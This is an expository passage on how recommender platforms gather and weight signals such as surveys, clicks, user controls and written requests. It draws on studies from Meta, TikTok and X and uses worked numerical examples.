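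A follow-up can help tell them apart. The app could show her science stories for a few weeks, then ask whether she wants to keep the topic. If she drops it, it was probably a passing thought. If she keeps it despite rarely opening the stories, the wish is at least stable. Such wishes can be serious. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, most people who could limit their own app use did so and kept the limits for weeks.

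### Who answers, and how carefully

Even a survey sent to a random sample can mislead, because the people who reply may differ from those who don't. Suppose 1,000 viewers get a survey about a video that 600 of them liked and 400 disliked. If 10% of those who liked it reply and 5% of those who disliked it do, the company receives 60 favourable answers and 20 unfavourable ones. It concludes that 75% of viewers liked the video, when 60% did.

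The LaunchCast ratings had the same problem, since people mostly rated songs they loved. A company can give more weight to replies from groups that rarely respond, such as a particular age group, but this doesn't help if the people within each group who disliked the video are the ones who stay silent.

Others reply without paying attention. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants earned $15 for reading news articles and voting on them. Ten of the articles contained an instruction to press a particular button. The researchers excluded 44 of the 146 participants (30%) for failing to press the right button in five or more of these articles. Ordinary users have no payment to lose if they tap at random to dismiss a survey.

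Survey fatigue is the loss of willingness or care that comes from answering too many questions. The news experiment doesn't measure it, because some participants may have been skimming from the start. To measure it, a platform would have to randomly vary how many surveys people get, then compare their answers to the same later question. Researchers already try to limit fatigue. Lu and colleagues, for example, took only the top three films from each recommender, partly for this reason. A platform has the same reason to ask each user very little, so it gets very few answers from any one person.

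### Controls that few people touch

User controls are always available, so a platform doesn't have to interrupt anyone, but very few people use them. Most platforms at the workshop said that at most a few percent of users actively used any control other than following accounts.

Defaults make a large difference to which settings people use. A 2021 Meta document, which Cunningham and colleagues cite from a court case, covers a setting that hides the number of likes on posts. Only 0.72% of people switched it on when it was off by default, while 35% left it on when it was on by default. If the two groups were alike, about a third of users kept whichever setting they were given, and neither figure shows how many wanted the likes hidden. In the second group, 65% switched it off, so people will change a setting if they notice it and care enough.

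Newer figures are similar. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) measured how often about 7,600 users of a video service reported a video or asked for it not to be recommended. About 60% did so for fewer than one in 1,000 of the videos they saw, and 96% for fewer than one in 100. These options take several taps, while swiping a video away takes one movement. So not complaining about a video is very weak evidence that someone was happy with it.

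Companies can raise these numbers with methods such as prompts and more visible buttons, which had increased participation as much as tenfold on one platform at the workshop. More use doesn't guarantee better recommendations, though. *Shape Your Feed* (2026) tested suggested requests that users could tap in a control that takes requests in ordinary language. The suggestions raised clicks on the control by 3.30% but did not significantly improve the feed on their own.

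Even when people give explicit feedback, it can be hard to interpret. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 active users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. People mainly used explicit feedback to remove inappropriate posts and make the feed more relevant. But the paper describes a design student who taps "Not interested" because her feed has become repetitive. She may still like fashion posts and just want fewer of them this week, but a recommender could treat the tap as a lasting dislike.

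Some people use controls against others. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 study of Twitter that found people reporting posts and accounts to benefit themselves or a cause. If a platform lowers a post's rank with every report, a few hundred organised users can bury something that thousands of readers like. Some platforms limit how much such signals can count. They have also explored giving each user a trust score, which helps decide whether a report should lower a post's rank at once or go to a human reviewer. These defences may also discount honest complaints, since a sudden wave of them can look much like a campaign.

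### Stated interests and clicks on a news app

*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) compared the interests users stated with what they clicked, using records from a mobile news app for January to June 2026. Users had to choose topics when they joined and could change them later. For 77.22% of the 698 users with suitable records, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests.

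Much of that agreement would have occurred anyway, because a single category received 69% of all clicks on this app. When Park shuffled the lists of interests among users, so that each person had somebody else's, the figure fell by about 16 percentage points, to 61.54%. With random lists of the same length, drawn according to how popular each category was, it was 54.81%.

Agreement was weaker beyond the top category. Park compared each user's stated interests with the three categories they clicked most, dividing the number of categories on both lists by the number on at least one. The median was 0.20, the score of a user who named three categories, only one of which was among their three most clicked.

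The app also stored how strongly each user was interested in each category. Park compared these weights with the user's clicks by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the proportions are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common:

similarity = (sum over categories of weight × click share) / (√(sum of squared weights) × √(sum of squared click shares))

The average was 0.452. A reader who gave equal weight to five subjects but clicked on only one would score about the same, at 1/√5, or 0.447. She may still have stated her interests sincerely. Perhaps only one of the five subjects was in the news that month.

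The mismatch alone can't show whether the clicks or the stated interests are misleading. About 65% of the clicks came through headline sections, where a big story attracts people whatever their usual interests, and a click shows only that someone opened an article, not that they read it. People chose their stated interests during a compulsory set-up, perhaps in a hurry, and the app kept only the latest version, so Park could not tell when anyone had last changed them. The mismatch is also harder to interpret because the third of users with the greatest mismatch had a median of only two clicks.

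Both measures may also be right, with one recording lasting interests and the other recording what was worth opening on a given day. Park does not treat the gap as a failure of the profiles. To find an error, the app would need a third kind of evidence. It could ask readers afterwards whether they were glad to have read an article, or show a random selection of subjects for a while to see what people click when the headlines don't influence them.

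### Preferences made while answering

Many psychologists and behavioural economists think that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, rather than report one they already have. On this view, the sitcom viewers had no rating in mind when the episode ended, so there was no correct answer for the survey to distort. They put a rating together from what they remembered, the labels on the scale and the number on the screen.

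The anchoring results support a moderate version of this view, in which the question influences the answer but doesn't wholly determine it. MovieLens users gave the same rating 60% of the time when they rated a film again, and shifting the prediction they were shown by one star moved their ratings by about a third of a star. People probably have firm opinions about films they loved or hated and vaguer ones about the rest, where the question has more influence.

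Asking people the same question repeatedly can help separate random error from real changes of mind. Suppose people rate the same films today, tomorrow and in a month. Random error should be equally large over either interval, while changes of opinion should build up with time. If the typical gap is 0.5 stars after a day and 0.7 after a month, the squared gaps are 0.25 and 0.49, which differ by 0.24. Opinions therefore moved by about √0.24, or 0.49 stars, over the month. If people remember their first answers, though, the ratings a day apart will agree too closely and the estimated change will be too large.

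A similar test would show whether the effect of anchoring lasts. A platform could show a random group of viewers inflated predictions when they rate a film, then ask them to rate it again a month later with no prediction shown. If the effect has gone, the prediction changed only the first rating. If it persists, either the prediction changed what people think of the film or they remember the rating they gave.

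Delayed questions can reveal regret that an immediate survey would miss. A platform could ask one random sample of viewers about a video as soon as it ends, and another the next morning. If approval drops overnight for videos about celebrity quarrels but not for those about bicycle repair, the drop suggests regret. But people forget videos quickly, and fewer may answer the next day. People can also be asked before they choose. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) records what people expect of films they haven't seen, which lets researchers distinguish a film that disappointed someone from one they never expected to like.

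Asking at a better time can't resolve every conflict between a person's answers. If a viewer consistently approves of a video at night and regrets it the next morning, neither answer is a mistake that asking again would correct.

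## How do platforms turn surveys and written requests into rankings?

Whenever a platform asks its survey question, it gets answers about very little of what people watch. According to *USM* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024), fewer than one in 10,000 video views on TikTok come with a survey answer. At that rate, someone who watches 100 short videos a day would answer a survey less than once every three months. To use surveys in ranking, the platform has to estimate what that person would have answered about all the other videos.

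### From a few answers to a score for every video

The platform first shows a short survey after a random sample of viewings. The sample has to include videos that people skipped, or the answers would cover only videos they chose to finish.

Next, the platform corrects for differences in who replies. Suppose it sends 500 surveys to daily users and 500 to occasional users.

| | Daily users | Occasional users | Total |
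|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys sent | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Replies | 100 | 25 | 125 |
| Favourable replies | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Weight on each reply | 5 | 20 | |
| Favourable replies after weighting | 400 | 200 | 600 |

Weighting the replies lowers the favourable share from 72% to 60%. This is inverse-propensity scoring again, using the chance that a person replies instead of the chance that she sees an item. TikTok trains a separate model to predict that chance for each survey it shows, and the number of surveys the person has answered before is one of the most important inputs.

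The platform then trains a model to predict the answers. TikTok's model uses information about the user, the video and its author, and has a separate output for each answer it predicts, such as "I don't like it" or a complaint that the video is sexually suggestive. The last step is to add these predictions to the value model:

final score = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + … + scores for likes, follows and other actions

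Each p is the predicted probability of one survey answer, and each w is the weight the company gives it. Suppose two videos both score 1.0 on everything else, and the weight on "I don't like it" is −2. If the model expects 10% of viewers like this one to dislike the first video and 30% to dislike the second, their final scores are 0.8 and 0.4. (How a company should choose the weight is a separate problem.)

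TikTok also tries to make up for the shortage of survey answers. It trains one model on the real answers, uses it to guess an answer for every video view that had no survey, and then trains a second model using those guesses. The second model is therefore trained on a much wider range of users and videos. But the guesses contain no new opinions, so if the first model is wrong about some kind of video, the second will probably be wrong about it too.

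After TikTok launched the system, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57%, and the rate at which surveyed users called videos inappropriate by 2.06%. The falls in reports and dislikes are more persuasive than the survey result, because users gave that feedback without a survey.

Predictions of survey answers are usually weak. At the 2024 workshop on non-engagement signals, Cunningham and colleagues heard that predicted and actual answers typically correlate at only about 0.2, which means the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in answers. Some of the remaining variation is unpredictable because people's own answers change from day to day.

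Predictions that are nearly useless for judging any single viewing can still improve a feed. Suppose answers on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of one point, predictions have a correlation of 0.2 with answers, and both follow a bell curve. If the platform picks the 10% of videos with the highest predictions, their average answer will be about 0.35 points higher than the average for all videos. That is a fifth of the roughly 1.75-point gain it would get from perfect predictions.

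### Meta's interest survey

In January 2026, Meta described a system of this kind, the User True Interest Survey, for Facebook's short-video feed, Reels. Each day, Meta picks some viewing sessions at random and asks, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" People answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta weights the replies to account for sampling and non-response, then reduces each one to a yes or a no. This makes the answers easier to model and removes some random variation, but it discards some of the difference between a weak match and a strong one.

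Facebook's main ranker already predicts how users will respond to each video. Meta trained a much smaller model that takes those predictions as inputs, along with information about the user's behaviour, the video and the user's interests. It estimates the probability that the user would say the video matches her interests. A few thousand survey answers a day are far too few to train a large ranker from scratch, but they can be enough to learn how the main ranker's predictions relate to those answers.

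Suppose the main ranker predicts that a viewer will watch both a celebrity quarrel and a bicycle guide to the end, but will share only the guide. If people who share videos usually say in surveys that those videos match their interests, the small model trained on survey answers will give the guide a higher score. This resembles the small survey Kleinberg and colleagues proposed for the inversion problem. The method cannot distinguish between two videos with identical inputs, even if the viewer feels very differently about them.

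Meta adds the survey model's score to the value model in the final ranking, so videos with a high predicted match get a modest boost and those with a low one move down. In candidate generation, Meta uses the survey model to rebuild each user's interest profile, which changes the videos the system fetches. It also trains some of the models that fetch candidates to imitate the survey model's scores. Without these changes to candidate generation, the survey score could only reorder the candidates the old system found, and users would not see the niche videos it missed.

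The company compared the model's predictions with those of an older rule of thumb for guessing interests. Precision, the share of predicted matches that users agreed were matches, rose from 48.3% to 63.2%. Recall, the share of all matches that the system found, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%. Overall accuracy rose from 59.5% to 71.5%. These figures imply that users counted about 39% of the videos as matches, so we can calculate how many mistakes each method made.

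| Per 1,000 surveyed videos | Old rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly predicted matches | 178 | 260 |
| Wrongly predicted matches | 191 | 151 |
| Matches missed | 215 | 133 |

The old rule was slightly less accurate than predicting "no match" for every video, which would have been right about 61% of the time but found nothing to recommend. The survey model is much better, but more than a third of the matches it predicts are still wrong.

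Meta then ran A/B tests with more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Violations of the platform's content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta also reports better retention, but gives no figure.

The change in ratings is good evidence that the model does what Meta trained it to do, since Meta trained it on answers to the same question. The rise in engagement is separate evidence that people responded to the new feed. However, the published figures don't distinguish the effect of the final ranking from the effect of the new candidates.

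### What an interest leaves out

Meta found that how well a video matches a user's interests depends on its sound, production style and mood as well as its topic, and on the user's reason for watching. But a video can match someone's interests even when she would rather not have seen it. Someone who watches political arguments every night and regrets it every morning could truthfully answer 5. A guide to mending a bicycle gear might get a 2 from someone with no interest in bicycles, even if it was the most useful video she saw all week. The survey question also doesn't cover whether she has had enough of a subject, or whether what she watched was true.

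*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared Meta's interest question with two others on a large social media platform. One asked whether the video was worth the person's time. The other, called Retentive Relevance, asked how likely the person was to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". The researchers, who work at Meta, collected nearly 200,000 answers from 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. Each survey could follow any recommended video, even one the person had not watched.

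For videos about learning, motivation and do-it-yourself, people's answers about returning correlated more strongly with their answers about time well spent (0.69) than with their answers about interests (0.55). For videos about celebrities, technology and fashion, the correlation was stronger with interests (0.65) than with time well spent (0.51). A platform that ranks by interest alone may therefore undervalue practical videos that people would come back for.

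### Asking people whether they will return

The main test of Retentive Relevance was whether it predicted retention. Bakhshi and colleagues built a model to predict whether each user would return to watch videos the next day, using 28 days of past engagement, that day's activity, details of the video and some facts about the user. They then added the user's answer to one survey question and measured how often the prediction was right.

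| Information in the model | All users | Users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| Records only | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Records and "likely to return" | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Records and "worth your time" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Records and "matches your interests" | 78.2% | 73.1% |

An answer about a single video improved the prediction by five percentage points, while the other two questions made no significant difference. The result is striking, but a question about returning should predict returning better than a question about interests.

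People may also expect to return without wanting to. Retentive Relevance measures what people expect to do, which may reflect enjoyment, habit or the fear of missing out. The students who would have paid to remove TikTok from their campus could truthfully have said they were "very likely" to return.

Meta's report of better retention from the interest survey is compatible with the last row of the table. A person's opinion of one video may be a weak predictor of whether she opens the app tomorrow, but a feed that is slightly better throughout may still bring more people back.

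To use the new question in ranking, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a simple model on the answers. They counted "likely" and "very likely" as positive and "unlikely" and "very unlikely" as negative, and left out neutral answers because including them made the predictions worse. If p is the predicted probability of a positive answer, the ranking score changes as follows:

- above 0.76, the video gains a fixed bonus, α
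- below 0.38, it loses β × (0.38 − p)
- in between, its score stays the same

The researchers set the upper threshold so that about 80% of the positive predictions above it were right. For the lower threshold, they aimed to have 60% of the negative predictions below it be right. Suppose α is 0.05 and β is 0.5.

| Video | Original score | p | Change | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity quarrel | 0.78 | 0.18 | −0.10 | 0.68 |
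| Quiz show | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Documentary | 0.70 | 0.85 | +0.05 | 0.75 |

The documentary moves from last to first. When the model is unsure, as with the quiz show, the platform leaves the engagement-based score alone.

In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, or about one extra session for every 3,300. The margin of error was nearly as large as the effect. Users also reported less content (down 1.36%) and tapped "Not interested" less often (down 2.6%), while likes rose by 0.169%. The paper labels these changes both as percentages and as percentage points, but only percentages make sense for a count such as sessions.

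The survey answer predicted retention far better than the new ranking increased it. This may be partly because the ranking used predicted answers, which are less accurate than real ones. It may also be because much of an answer reflects the person, such as how attached she is to the app, and reordering her videos won't change that. The clearest benefit was less unwanted content. In the published version of the paper, Bakhshi and colleagues added that a test on next-day retention and a two-week experiment cannot establish long-term value to users.

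### Learning from rare taps

Platforms also learn from user controls. In 2022 Facebook added "Show more" and "Show less" buttons to some posts. It has since renamed them "Interested" and "Not interested", according to an update to Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022).

Someone might tap one of these buttons once a month but like posts every day. Meta's *The new AI-powered feature designed to improve Feed for everyone* (2022) describes a model that turns a user's profile and recent activity into one list of numbers and each post into another. To make up for the scarcity of taps, Meta first trained the model on plentiful data, such as likes and shares, then adjusted it using the taps.

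Meta trained the model only on posts where people had tapped one of the buttons, so the model estimates which button a person would choose if she had to choose one, even for people who have never used either. This assumes that people who never use the buttons have much the same tastes as people with similar histories who do. If Meta had instead treated every untapped post as unwanted, the model would have predicted that almost nobody would ever tap "Show more", and that prediction would have hardly affected the ranking.

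A tap is also ambiguous. In Meta's example, someone who taps "Show less" on a cousin's post about a new convertible may want fewer posts from the cousin or fewer about cars. By December 2025, Facebook was letting people explain why they disliked a post or reel, according to Meta's *Making it Easier to Create, Discover, and Share Content on Facebook* (2025). A comment such as "fewer car posts" would make clear which they meant.

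### Preferences in sentences

Until recently, recommender systems could make little use of written requests such as "slow detective stories without much blood", because the standard method, collaborative filtering, predicts what someone will like from the choices of people with similar histories. Large language models can compare such requests with descriptions of the items.

Written descriptions help most when the system knows little else about the person. *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (2023) collected people's descriptions of their tastes, lists of items they liked, and ratings of both recommended and randomly chosen items. Language models given only the descriptions did about as well as collaborative filtering given a short list of liked items. The random items make the test fairer because they include things a recommender would not have picked.

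*Text as the Richest Preference Signal* extends the comparison to people with longer histories. It tested records of users' interactions with items, written profiles of their tastes, and tables of features that a language model had extracted from the profiles. Predictions from text were far better than collaborative filtering for people with little history, and remained competitive as the histories grew. The tables kept most of the useful information, and a platform can store and check a short list of features more easily than a page of prose.

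Combining the three gave the best results, so a person's description of her tastes and her history evidently each contain information the other lacks. But these experiments only tested how well text predicts people's choices and ratings, not how well it works as a request for something different.

### Written requests on Facebook

On 13 October 2026, Meta announced a control called Your Algorithm for Facebook's main feed and Reels. Facebook lists topics based on what each user does in the app, and users can add or delete topics. They can also type what they want into a chatbot prompt, according to *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026). Meta's *User Control*, a guide to the settings on its platforms, lists the feature beside a similar one called "Dear Algo".

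The announcement also covered feedback on single posts. Postoria's *Facebook's Your Algorithm* (2026), a marketing guide, reports that people who tap "Interested" or "Not interested" may now get follow-up questions, which they can answer in their own words. Meta says the feed can respond within the same session. Language models interpret the comments alongside existing signals such as viewing, so a request adds to the behavioural record rather than replacing it.

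Platforms have only partly disclosed what happens when a user's later behaviour conflicts with a request. Meta's engineers explained in November that a newly added interest gets extra weight for a limited period (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*). Facebook's earlier buttons worked similarly. The company said in 2022 that "Show more" would "temporarily increase the ranking score" of a post and others like it (quoted in Thurrott, *Facebook Gives Users More Control Over Their Newsfeed*). Postoria notes that the October announcement contained no formula for weighing written preferences against other signals.

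Suppose a viewer adds "science" to her list, and the system temporarily boosts science videos in her feed. If she watches them, the system also counts her viewing as evidence of interest, and the topic can stay in her feed after the boost ends. If she keeps swiping past them to the celebrity quarrels, the system collects evidence against science while the boost fades. Her feed will then probably drift back to quarrels unless Facebook gives her request some lasting weight.

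Temporary weight suits some requests better than others. Someone who wants football during a tournament may be glad not to have to cancel it afterwards. Someone who wants to read more science for years would have to notice the drift and ask again. (Whether the system should be bound by her request is a further question.)

### Reminding people what they asked for

People seldom ask again. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) built a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that sometimes prompts them to. A user names a subject and chooses "See More" or "Avoid". Compass uses a language model to turn this into a short list of matching kinds of video, then refines the list as she browses. If she asked for scientific facts and a video about human culture comes up, it may ask whether she wants more like that. If she watches several gaming clips and then dislikes one, it may suggest avoiding games.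 It also shows her occasional summaries of what she has watched.

Compass changes the feed directly by inserting and removing videos. It also sends YouTube simulated behaviour that fits the user's requests, so that YouTube's own recommender moves towards them. Compass repeats this regularly because the user's real behaviour keeps moving the feed away from those requests.

Barua and colleagues tested it with 15 people over 10 days. Some used the full system, and the others used a version in which they had to write their preferences and start each adjustment themselves.

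| | Full Compass | Manual version |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to stated preferences, per person | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Share of the feed that users wanted to see | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on it | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Usability score | 84.1 | 83.2 |

One change among seven people would give an average of 0.14. People with the manual version often forgot it existed or lost track of what they had asked for. They started fewer than two adjustments each on average, even though their feeds matched their wishes less well. The prompts didn't make the full version noticeably harder to use.

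The groups were tiny, and ten days is too short to tell whether people would tire of the questions. The two versions also differed in more than one way, and Barua and colleagues attribute most of the better match to the automatic simulated behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how much the reminders would achieve alone. Still, the watch-time figures suggest that people watched what they had asked for when it kept appearing.

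Compass works from outside YouTube and can't submit a written request, so it has to simulate behaviour. This adds actions that nobody took to YouTube's records, and if millions of people used such a tool, the records would become a less accurate guide to what people watch. A platform could avoid creating false data by storing the written request itself.

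## How should the different signals be weighted?

A platform that stores a viewer's written request also has her clicks, her watch time and a prediction of how she would answer a survey. When these signals favour different videos, the ranking depends on how much weight each one gets. A signal can deserve little weight because it has little to do with what she wants, or because the platform has too little data to predict it well.

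### Preference and confidence

Weighting is a problem even with one kind of signal. Suppose a household watched a film once and a weekly series four times. A recommender that treats these counts as ratings will score the series four times as high, even though the household may have liked the film more. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008) addresses this problem for a digital television service that had viewing records but no ratings. Its method turns each count into two numbers, a preference and a confidence.

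Let r be the number of times a user watched a programme, where 0.7 means 70% of it. Then

preference p = 1 if r is above 0, and 0 otherwise

confidence c = 1 + α × r

They found that setting α to 40 worked well. The model describes each user by a list of numbers, x, and each programme by another list, y. To predict a preference, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, written x·y. Training looks for the lists that minimise

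loss = sum of c × (p − x·y)² + λ × (sum of the squares of all the numbers in the lists)

The first sum covers every pair of user and programme, including programmes the user never watched. The second part penalises large numbers, which keeps the model from fitting noise in the data, and λ sets the strength of that penalty.

| Times watched | Preference | Confidence | Cost of predicting 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
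| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 21 | 5.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 41 | 10.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 161 | 40.25 |
| 100 | 1 | 4,001 | 1,000.25 |

Watching a programme repeatedly leaves the preference at 1 but increases the penalty for a wrong prediction, so training fits frequently watched programmes more closely. Never watching a programme counts as weak evidence against it, since the household may not have known it was on.

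Some counts ran into the hundreds, for instance where a recorder had taped the same programme for many hours a day. Hu and colleagues therefore used a logarithmic version for their tests:

c = 1 + α × log(1 + r/ε), with ε = 10⁻⁸

One hundred viewings get about 98 times the weight of one under the first rule, and about 1.25 times under the second. The researchers also gave less weight to programmes that came on because nobody had changed the channel. The third programme in a row counted for half, and the fifth for about 2%. Video services could treat autoplay the same way.

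The test used four weeks of records from about 300,000 set-top boxes to predict the following week's viewing, leaving out programmes the household had already watched. The score is how far down each household's ranked list, on average, the programmes it went on to watch appeared, from 0% at the top to 100% at the bottom. Random ranking would score 50%.

| Method | Average position of watched programmes |
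|---|---|
| Most popular programmes first | 16.46% |
| Counts treated as strength of preference | 13.40% |
| Similarity between programmes | 10.74% |
| Preference without confidence | 10.49% |
| Preference with confidence | 8.56% |

Separating preference from confidence clearly helps to predict viewing. But high confidence means only that the viewing was unlikely to be accidental. If someone watches the same political argument show every night and regrets it every morning, the method will assign very high confidence to her liking it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their test measures how well a model predicts behaviour, which they say is not the purpose of a recommender.

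### The value model

A feed also has to combine actions of different kinds. One crude method is to convert everything into ratings, for example by counting every view as four stars out of five. Jannach and colleagues call this popular but inappropriate, because the implicit signals outweigh the real ratings. If someone gave ten films two stars each and watched 90 others without rating them, their average would be 3.8 stars.

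Most large feeds instead use a linear value model, a weighted sum of predicted actions. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, quote TikTok's version from leaked documents:

score = P(like) × w₁ + P(comment) × w₂ + expected playing time × w₃ + P(play) × w₄

The weights set how much each signal counts relative to the others. If a comment has ten times the weight of a like, a 1% chance of a comment counts as much as a 10% chance of a like. Cunningham and colleagues report that real formulas often have hundreds of extra terms, or weights that change with the context. In 2021, for example, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to raise the rank of political posts.

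Facebook also provides the best-known example of a badly chosen weight. When it added emoji reactions such as "love", "haha" and "angry" to the like button, it gave each one five times the weight of a like. Suppose 10% of readers would like a friend's holiday photo, while 4% would like a political post and another 2% would react to it with "angry". Counting only these signals, the political post would rank higher, with 14 points per 100 readers against 10 for the photo.

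| | Holiday photo | Political post |
|---|---|---|
| Score from likes | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Score from "angry", at five times a like | 0 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The political post comes first because it annoys people. Facebook's internal research found that giving the "angry" reaction a high weight led to more misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that Facebook had cut that weight to zero in 2020. People then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and their activity on Facebook did not fall.

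Facebook wrongly assumed that a reaction that takes more effort than a like must mean more approval. An angry reaction is an explicit signal, so a platform can't avoid such mistakes simply by preferring explicit signals to implicit ones.

That assumption has some basis if the aim is to keep people coming back. Participants at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop said that actions requiring more effort or intent, such as bookmarking a post or writing a long comment, tend to matter more for retention. Platforms still find it hard to work out which exact weights would maximise retention, because experiments have to be large and long, so a company can try only a few combinations. Past data is plentiful, but it may not show whether commenting itself affects retention, because people who comment a lot may differ from other users in ways that also affect whether they return. Employees therefore choose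 the weights using A/B tests, surveys and their own judgement.

### X's published weights

X has disclosed more than its rivals about how it weights different signals. It published a set of weights in 2023, when it was still called Twitter. In August 2026 it released a much fuller version of the code behind its "For You" feed, including the weights, according to Slashdot. At the time, a copied link counted as much as 40 likes, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*.

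The weights have since changed. The table below uses values listed in early December 2026 by Peter Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of the chatbot Claude, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. They are one person's reading of the code.

| Predicted action | Weight | Equivalent in likes |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the link | 20 | 28 |
| Sending the post by direct message | 5 | 7 |
| Following the author | 4 | 6 |
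| Like | 0.708 | 1 |
| Click | 0.274 | 0.4 |
| Bookmark | 0 | 0 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 | −44 |
| "Not interested" | −55.72 | −79 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 | −83 |
| Reporting the post | −234 | −331 |

By this account, explicit rejections have very large weights. The penalty for "not interested" was −43.2 in August and has grown by 29% since. However, each weight multiplies a predicted probability, and few people ever tap "not interested". A one-in-1,000 chance of that tap cancels a 7.9% chance of a like. To know which signal has more influence on the feed, we would also need to know how much the predictions vary from post to post, because even a heavily weighted signal can't affect the ranking if the model predicts the same probability for every post.

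The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted that the 2023 formula also gave negative feedback a high weight, and described this as a benefit because users could improve their feeds by teaching the algorithm what they didn't want. It added that platforms change their weights frequently. X's code shows which weights the company chose, but it doesn't show whether they serve its users.

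### Faithfulness and noise

Milli and colleagues asked how to weight behaviours if the aim is to show people what they would value on reflection. They describe each behaviour by three properties. Value-faithfulness is how much more often the behaviour occurs on items the user values than on items the user does not. Noise is how much the platform's prediction of the behaviour would vary if its model were trained on a different sample of data. Strategy-robustness is how hard it is for producers to manipulate the behaviour.

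These properties often conflict. People click on all sorts of things, so a click has low faithfulness, but platforms record so many clicks that they can predict them precisely. A favourable survey answer is much more faithful, but a model trained on a few thousand answers makes noisy predictions.

The mathematical model has one user and two items, one of which she values more. The platform predicts each behaviour for each item, applies its weights and puts the item with the higher score first. The prediction errors follow a bell curve, and errors for different behaviours are independent. Milli and colleagues prove that the best weights for the user are proportional to

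value-faithfulness ÷ variance

where the variance is the square of the typical prediction error. For any set of weights, the chance that the better item comes first is

Φ( sum of weight × faithfulness ÷ √(2 × sum of weight² × variance) )

The top of the fraction is the better item's average lead, and the bottom is the typical error in that lead. The 2 appears because both items' scores contain errors. Φ converts the ratio into a probability using the bell curve, so a ratio of 0 gives 50% and a ratio of 2 gives 97.7%.

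Suppose clicks have a faithfulness of 0.2 and a variance of 0.01, while predicted survey answers have a faithfulness of 0.6 and a variance of 0.09. Dividing faithfulness by variance gives 20 for clicks and 6.67 for predicted survey answers, a ratio of three to one, so the best weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

| Weight on clicks | Weight on survey | Average lead | Typical error | Better item comes first |
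|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 97.7% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 96.3% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 94.1% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 92.1% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 92.1% |

The third row shows weights based on faithfulness alone. They give the better item a larger average lead than the best weights do, but they increase the error even more. Equal weights would do better than these. The best weights give the survey only a third as much weight as clicks, even though it is three times as faithful, because its predictions are so noisy.

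A platform can change this by collecting more survey answers. If it cut the variance of its survey predictions from 0.09 to 0.03, equal weights would be best, and the better item would come first 99.8% of the time. So a low weight on surveys may be right for the data a platform has, and also a good reason to run more surveys.

More data doesn't help if the company is wrong about faithfulness. Suppose clicks had a faithfulness of only 0.05, because much of what people click on is clickbait, and the company kept its weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The better item would come first 89.4% of the time, which is less often than if the company ignored clicks and used only the survey.

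The example assumed independent errors, but a second signal adds less when it shares the first signal's errors. Meta's survey model takes the main ranker's predictions as inputs, so its errors on a video may be in the same direction as the ranker's. If the errors in the example had a correlation of 0.5, the best weights would be the same, but the better item would come first only 94.9% of the time.

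The formula is less reliable for real feeds, which rank many items. Milli and colleagues simulated many items and two behaviours, clicking and recommending. When all the valued items were equally likely to attract each behaviour, the formula's weights closely matched the best ones. When some valued items attracted far more clicks or recommendations than others, the formula's weights could differ noticeably from the best ones. Since valuable posts on a real platform range from jokes to tax advice, the formula is better used to choose which weights to test than to set them directly.

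### A test on Facebook links

Milli and colleagues tried the formula on a dataset of about 70 million links shared on Facebook. The dataset includes each link's number of views and of each reaction, broken down by age, gender and political leaning. They ranked the links that had received at least 100,000 views in a given month of 2017, using weights calculated from the previous month's data.

The data contain no record of whether people valued what they read, so the researchers assumed that a "love" reaction meant they did. They set the faithfulness of every other reaction to its correlation with "love". A link's total value was the sum of its reaction counts, each multiplied by that reaction's faithfulness.

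The researchers compared three sets of weights. One used faithfulness divided by variance and gave the most weight to "love" and "wow". Another used faithfulness alone and weighted "love" and "like" most heavily. The third was Facebook's own, with five points for each emoji and one for a like. The first set produced the most value by their measure. The links it ranked highest also contained less misinformation, as judged by Facebook's outside fact-checkers, and came from more reputable websites.

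The result on value is hard to interpret because it relies on "love" reactions to measure value. People may love a photo of a rescued dog and feel only sadness at a report on a flood, but be more glad to have read the report. The measure would still score the report low. The test shows that allowing for noise helps a platform find links that attract "love" and similar reactions, which would be useful only if those reactions track value.

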